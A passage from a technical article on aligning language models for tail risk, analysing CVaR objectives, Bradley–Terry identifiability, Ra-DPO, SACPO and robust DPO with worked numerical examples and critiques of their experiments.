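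Developers who fit rewards to comparisons have to set these constants, often by convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work shifted the rewards to average zero on each prompt. DPO's implied reward uses another convention, in which exp(r/β) averages 1 under the reference policy on every prompt. In the two-prompt example, both conventions amount to setting c = 0. The prompts then count as equally hard, even if a failure on one is a harmless typo and a failure on the other is dangerous medical advice.

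Annotators could supply the missing constants by comparing answers across prompts, for example by judging whether a bad answer to one question is worse than a bad answer to another. Absolute ratings would also work if annotators used the same scale for every prompt. A classifier that scores all text for toxicity already provides a common scale, so the problem arises mainly when the reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

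### Rankings, cycles and mixed opinions

The Bradley–Terry model recovers the size of a reward gap from how often people disagree. If the data show only which response is better, any reward function that ranks the responses in the same order fits equally well, so the data determine neither the reward gaps nor the CVaR threshold.

Suppose the response with reward 2 in the five-response example had a reward of 1.5 instead. The ranking would be the same, but F(1) = 0.646 would exceed F(1.5) = 0.400, and the optimal threshold would fall from 2 to 1. The response's density ratio is 148 times that of the response with reward 1 when its reward is 2, but the two ratios are equal when its reward is 1.5. A ranking would be enough to construct a quantilizer that keeps a fixed top share q of the reference's responses.

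Sometimes no reward function fits the preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how real preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance because a different quality matters in each comparison. The CVaR of reward then has no clear meaning until someone decides how to turn preferences into scores. Win rates against a fixed distribution μ are one option, since they exist even when preferences form cycles, but a different μ can change the scores and therefore the CVaR threshold.

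*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify how preferences vary among annotators, and that identifying this variation requires rankings of at least three responses. A 50 percent preference might mean that everyone is indifferent between two responses, or that half the annotators find the first response harmful and the other half find the second one harmful. A Bradley–Terry fit gives both responses the same reward in either case, so maximizing the CVaR of that reward cannot protect people whose objections cancel out in the average.

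## Preference-based methods that include a risk measure

Several preference-based methods include a risk measure such as CVaR. They may apply it to the next token, the whole response or the preference data, and these choices lead to different policies.

### Nested and whole-response risk

CVaR as used so far is a static risk measure, because it looks once at the distribution of reward over whole responses. A nested risk measure works backwards through the response. At each partial response s, it replaces the uncertain value of what follows by the CVaR over the next token:

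N(s) = CVaR_α of N(st), where the policy draws the next token t.

For a finished response, N(y) = r(y), and the nested risk of the policy is N at the prompt.

Suppose every response has two tokens. The first is a or b, and the second makes the response right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0). With α = 0.2, three policies show how much the two measures can differ.

| Policy | Probability of b | Wrong after a | Wrong after b | Wrong overall | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
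|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 4% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Static CVaR ranks policy 1 first and nested CVaR ranks it last. Policy 1 fails rarely, and only after the first token b. The worst fifth of second tokens after b are all wrong, so N(b) = 0. Since b also makes up the worst fifth of first tokens, the policy's nested value is 0. In effect, the nested measure averages reward over only the worst fifth of second tokens that follow the worst fifth of first tokens.

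Zhao and colleagues describe nested measures as more conservative than static ones, which is often true but not for policy 3. Under the static measure, failures make up 95 percent of the policy's worst fifth of responses. Under the nested measure, half of the worst fifth of first tokens is the token a, which has a value of 0.5.

A nested measure also depends on how the text is split into tokens. If a tokenizer merged the two tokens into one, each policy's nested CVaR would equal its static CVaR. However, nested measures allow ordinary dynamic programming, in which the value of a partial response depends only on what can follow it, whereas maximizing static CVaR requires one threshold for the whole response.

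Zhao and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn under either measure from preferences alone. In each episode, their algorithm, RA-PbRL, runs two policies and observes which outcome a person prefers. They assume that the reward is a linear function of known features of the whole episode, and that the learner knows how reward gaps translate into preference probabilities. The total shortfall from the best policy then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall tends to zero. The proof covers any measure that averages reward quantiles with bounded weights. This includes CVaR, whose largest weight is 1/α, but not VaR, which puts all its weight on one quantile.

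This result does not solve the problem studied here, because Zhao and colleagues use no KL penalty and their policies are deterministic, so all the risk comes from the environment. A deterministic language model always gives the same response to a prompt, so both risk measures equal the reward of that response. The best policy therefore gives the highest-reward response at every α, as it does when β is zero.

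### The objective and optimum of Ra-DPO

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, adapt the nested recursion to language models. Their method, Ra-DPO, extends token-level DPO (TDPO), which measures divergence from the reference one token at a time. For each partial response s in the data, Ra-DPO chooses next-token probabilities to maximize

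E_{t∼π(·|s)}[Q(s, t) − Φ(s)] − β KL(π(·|s)‖π_ref(·|s)).

Q(s, t) is the nested value of letting the reference policy finish the response after token t. Φ(s) is the CVaR of Q(s, t) over next tokens t. (The paper also allows entropic risk.)

The paper's definitions do not make clear which distribution the risk measure uses. The recursion of Zhao and colleagues applies it to the distribution of the environment's next state, which is not random for text, so the risk measure would have no effect. The derivation of the loss instead applies it to next tokens drawn from the reference policy, and the description here follows that version.

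Φ(s) does not depend on π, so the Gibbs argument gives the optimum at each step:

π(t|s) = π_ref(t|s) exp(Q(s, t)/β) / Z(s).

This is a Gibbs policy in a risk-adjusted value, and it differs from the CVaR optimum for whole responses. For example, when responses are one token long, nothing follows that token, so Q equals the reward and the policy is the ordinary Gibbs policy at every α, while the CVaR optimum still has its threshold and flat top.

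With longer responses, the risk adjustment does change the policy, but it can push the policy in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, token a leads to the responses with rewards 1 and 3, and b leads to those with rewards −4, 0 and 2. With α = 0.2 and β = 1, the reference's completions have a CVaR of 1 after a and −1.82 after b. Ra-DPO therefore penalizes b, even though the policy could easily avoid the bad completions at the next token. Its optimum chooses a 93 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the CVaR optimum. As a result, it gives the mediocre response with reward 1 in 48 percent of cases, and its CVaR is 0.96 instead of 1.96.

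Zhang and colleagues also state that a new policy is at least as good as the old one if its average advantage is never negative. The average advantage is E[Q(s, t) − Φ(s)], with Φ(s) computed under the old policy. This condition is not sufficient when the risk measure applies to tokens. Suppose the old policy gives one-token responses with rewards 0 and 1 equally often, and α = 0.5, so Φ = 0. A new policy that gives rewards −1 and 1 equally often has an average advantage of zero, so it meets the condition. But it lowers the mean reward from 0.5 to 0 and the CVaR from 0 to −1.

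### From the token-level policy to a pairwise loss

Along a response, Q for each token equals Φ at the partial response that ends with that token. The differences Q − Φ therefore add up to r(y) minus Φ at the prompt. Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so Φ at the prompt cancels in the Bradley–Terry model.

Taking logarithms of the optimal policy gives Q(s, t) = β log ρ(t|s) + β log Z(s), where ρ(t|s) is π(t|s)/π_ref(t|s). Adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the CVaR, so log Z(s) cancels from Q − Φ. What remains is

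r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β Σ_s CVaR_{t∼π_ref}[log ρ(t|s)] + constant,

where the sum covers every partial response s along y. The first term is DPO's implied reward, and the second is new. Putting this expression into the logistic loss gives a method that needs no separate reward model. If the data cover all pairs and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the token-level policy above is the only minimizer, as working backwards from the last token shows. For one-token responses the new term is the same for both, and the loss is exactly DPO's.

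Zhang and colleagues move the minus sign inside the risk measure and write the new term as β times a sum of Φ[log(1/ρ)]. This leaves a mean unchanged but can change CVaR, because it switches tails. For example, if the reference gives two tokens probability 0.5 each, the trained policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and α = 0.5, then with lower-tail CVaR, −CVaR[log ρ] is 0.92 but CVaR[log(1/ρ)] is −0.47. The loss is correct only if the CVaR of log(1/ρ) uses the upper tail. The paper's theory assumes a concave risk measure, which means the lower tail, but its appendix defines CVaR with the upper tail, so the software may well compute the right quantity.

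A second version, Ra-DPO₂, multiplies the difference between the two responses' new terms by a weight w. It also blocks the gradient through the preferred response's term, because the loss would otherwise favor further drift along preferred responses. At w = 0 the loss is DPO's, and at w = 1 its optimum is the token-level policy. Zhang and colleagues used weights from 0.3 to 0.9, a compromise between the two.

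### What the Ra-DPO experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews, and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's HH dataset. They measured how often the implied reward ranked the preferred response first and how far the model drifted from the reference. Ra-DPO usually drifted less than TDPO and ranked pairs as well or better. In runs with three random seeds, its ranking accuracy was comparable to TDPO's and more stable. We should expect some of the reduction in drift, because both methods used β = 0.1 and replacing a mean with a tail average makes the drift term larger.

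Zhang and colleagues also used AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, to compare the models trained on HH. The table ranks the methods by their reported length-controlled win rates (in percent) against a GPT-4 model. The error margins are at most 0.6 points for these rates and 1.9 points for the plain win rates.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-DPO₂ | 55.7 | 52.1 |
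| Ra-DPO₁ | 53.9 | 53.5 |
| TDPO₁ | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| TDPO₂ | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| PPO | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| KTO | 50.2 | 51.5 |
| DPO | 44.7 | 51.1 |

The plain win rates are too close to separate the methods. Ra-DPO has better length-controlled rates, but a Pythia model of this size should not beat GPT-4 half the time. Either the judge, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, could not distinguish good answers from bad ones, or the paper mixes up the judge and the opponent.

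None of these experiments measures the worst responses. Zhang and colleagues say they want to reduce the risk of damaging the model's abilities when it moves away from the reference. They warn that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective against harmful content or toxicity, and for those tasks they suggest adding risk awareness to methods that model safety separately.

### Stepwise alignment with a safety constraint

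One such method is SACPO, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024). It maximizes mean reward subject to a minimum mean safety score g. Let m be the price of the constraint, meaning the weight on g that makes the constraint hold. The optimum is the Gibbs policy for r + mg, and

π_ref exp((r + mg)/β) = [π_ref exp(r/β)] · exp(g/(β/m)).

A developer can therefore align the model for reward and then realign the result for safety with KL weight β/m, and the order of the two steps does not affect the outcome.

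*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (December 2025), a follow-up to Ra-DPO, replaces the means in this scheme with nested risk measures at the token level. Zhang, Li and colleagues report high helpfulness, strong safety and far fewer rare but severe unsafe responses. This is closer to the goal of CVaR than Ra-DPO's experiments were, but a nested measure can still rank policies differently from the tail of whole responses, as the two-token example showed.

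The stepwise idea also works for static CVaR. Let π_r be the Gibbs policy for the reward, with normalizer Z_r. The Gibbs identity gives

E_π[r] + m CVaR_α(g) − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z_r + m [ CVaR_α(g) − (β/m) KL(π‖π_r) ].

The second step is the CVaR problem studied here, with π_r as the reference policy and β/m as the KL weight. Unlike in SACPO, the reward step must come first, because the best threshold depends on the policy the CVaR step starts from.

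Because of the jumps described earlier, adjusting the multiplier m cannot produce every policy. Suppose that the reward is constant, safety is pass/fail, α is 0.2 and the reference policy fails 30 percent of the time. A safety CVaR of at least 0.2 allows at most 16 percent failures, and the policy that meets this requirement with the least divergence fails exactly 16 percent of the time. No value of m yields that policy, because the failure rate jumps from 30 to 12 percent as m rises.

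### Worst cases over data and annotators

Some robust methods take the worst case over the preference data instead. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that preferences vary with region, demographic group and language and change over time, while a training dataset is fixed. Distributionally robust methods minimize the loss under the worst distribution in a set around the training data. Related methods protect the group of annotators whose preferences the model fits worst.

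This kind of robustness does not make a model's own bad responses rarer. Suppose every group has the same Bradley–Terry preferences and only the frequency of each pair is uncertain. The Gibbs policy then minimizes the expected DPO loss on every pair, so it also minimizes the loss under the worst mixture of pairs. In the five-response example at β = 1, the robust method would still produce a response with reward below 2 about 32 percent of the time. If the labels can also shift, the robust loss tends to treat preferences as less certain, which keeps the policy closer to the reference.

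CVaR over responses does not protect people if other people's preferences cancel out their objections in the fitted reward. RA-PbRL has the same limitation because it estimates one reward function for everybody, although Zhao and colleagues motivate it partly with responses that harm only a minority of users.

### Fitting a reward and then training for the tail

The two-stage route from preferences to the CVaR optimum fits a reward and then trains on the pseudo-reward. A developer who already has a DPO model can use its implied reward, β₀ log(π_DPO(y)/π_ref(y)), instead of training a separate reward model. Here β₀ is the KL weight that DPO used, and the new KL weight β can differ from it.

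These methods are weakest at estimating the reward of bad responses. If the reference policy supplies both responses in each pair, a response it produces once in a thousand attempts appears in about 20 of 10,000 comparisons. Each of these comparisons also provides little information, because a bad response nearly always loses. Each comparison adds precision proportional to p(1 − p) to the estimated reward gap, where p is the preference probability. Estimating a gap of 4 as precisely as a gap near zero therefore takes about 14 times as many comparisons.

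The optimal policy depends little on the exact reward of a response far below the threshold. If the disastrous response in the five-response example had a reward of −8 instead of −4, the reference's CVaR would fall from −1 to −2, but the optimal policy would hardly change. Scoring a bad response near or above the threshold is a more serious mistake, as the table shows for α = 0.2 and β = 1.

| Score given to the response with true reward −4 | Its probability under the resulting policy | True CVaR |
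|---|---|---|
| −4 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.92 |
| 1.48 | 1.2% | 1.59 |
| 2 | 14% | −2.29 |

The developer would get the score of 1.48 from a DPO model with β₀ = 1 that learned all the other rewards correctly but left the disastrous response at its reference probability. DPO makes most poor responses less likely, so a response whose probability it leaves unchanged appears better than average. In the last row, the policy is worse than the reference, but the developer's scores would still give a CVaR of 1.96. Checking the trained policy therefore requires new human judgements.

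A developer can reduce this danger by giving low scores to responses that few comparisons cover. Doing so does limited harm when the response is good. Scoring the best response in the example at −4 lowers the objective from 0.805 to 0.624, whereas scoring the disastrous one at 2 lowers the CVaR by more than 4. New comparisons are most useful when they pair a doubtful response with one whose reward is close to the threshold η, because the policy depends mainly on which side of η a response's reward falls.

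### Mixing the mean with CVaR

The other route changes the objective slightly, to

(1 − λ) E_π[r] + λ CVaR_α(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref), with λ between 0 and 1.

Liang and Yu study this mixture. The optimal policy's log density ratio rises with reward at rate (1 − λ)/β above η and (1 − λ + λ/α)/β below it, so the policy preserves the order of the rewards even among good responses.

This makes it possible to recover the rewards. Let b be a response whose reward equals η, and let s(y) be β times the log density ratio of y minus that of b. Then

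r(y) − η = s(y)/(1 − λ) if s(y) ≥ 0, and s(y)/(1 − λ + λ/α) if s(y) < 0.

Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry model gives a pairwise logistic loss. Its minimizer is the optimal policy for the mixture if the data cover all pairs and b is at the optimal threshold. This is consistent with the limit on pairwise losses, because choosing b requires information about all the other responses. If the first choice of b is wrong, the developer can recover the rewards from the fitted policy, compute the right threshold from reference samples and train again.

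When λ is close to 1, the mixture's optimum is nearly optimal for pure CVaR. Its shortfall on the pure CVaR objective is at most (1 − λ)R, where R is the range of rewards, because the two objectives differ by at most that amount for any policy. In the five-response example, the shortfall is much smaller.

| λ | Threshold | Reward below 2 | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.2 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gibbs) | none | 32% | 1.86 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
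| 0.5 | 1 | 43% | 1.70 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.3% | 2.17 | 1.93 | 1.13 |
| 1 (pure CVaR) | 2 | 0.9% | 2.16 | 1.96 | 1.15 |

At λ = 0.9, the policy scores 0.803 on the pure CVaR objective, where the maximum is 0.805. The threshold can also jump as λ changes, as the row for λ = 0.5 shows. At that λ the threshold is 1, so responses with reward 1 are not penalized as shortfalls, and the policy produces responses with reward below 2 more often than the Gibbs policy does.

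Rewards above the threshold become harder to recover as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.9 and β = 1, the responses with rewards 2 and 3 differ by only 0.1 in log density ratio, so a fitting error of 0.1 changes the recovered gap by one unit of reward. For two responses below the threshold, the same error changes the recovered gap by only about 0.02. A smaller λ makes the rewards above the threshold easier to recover but moves the policy further from the CVaR optimum.
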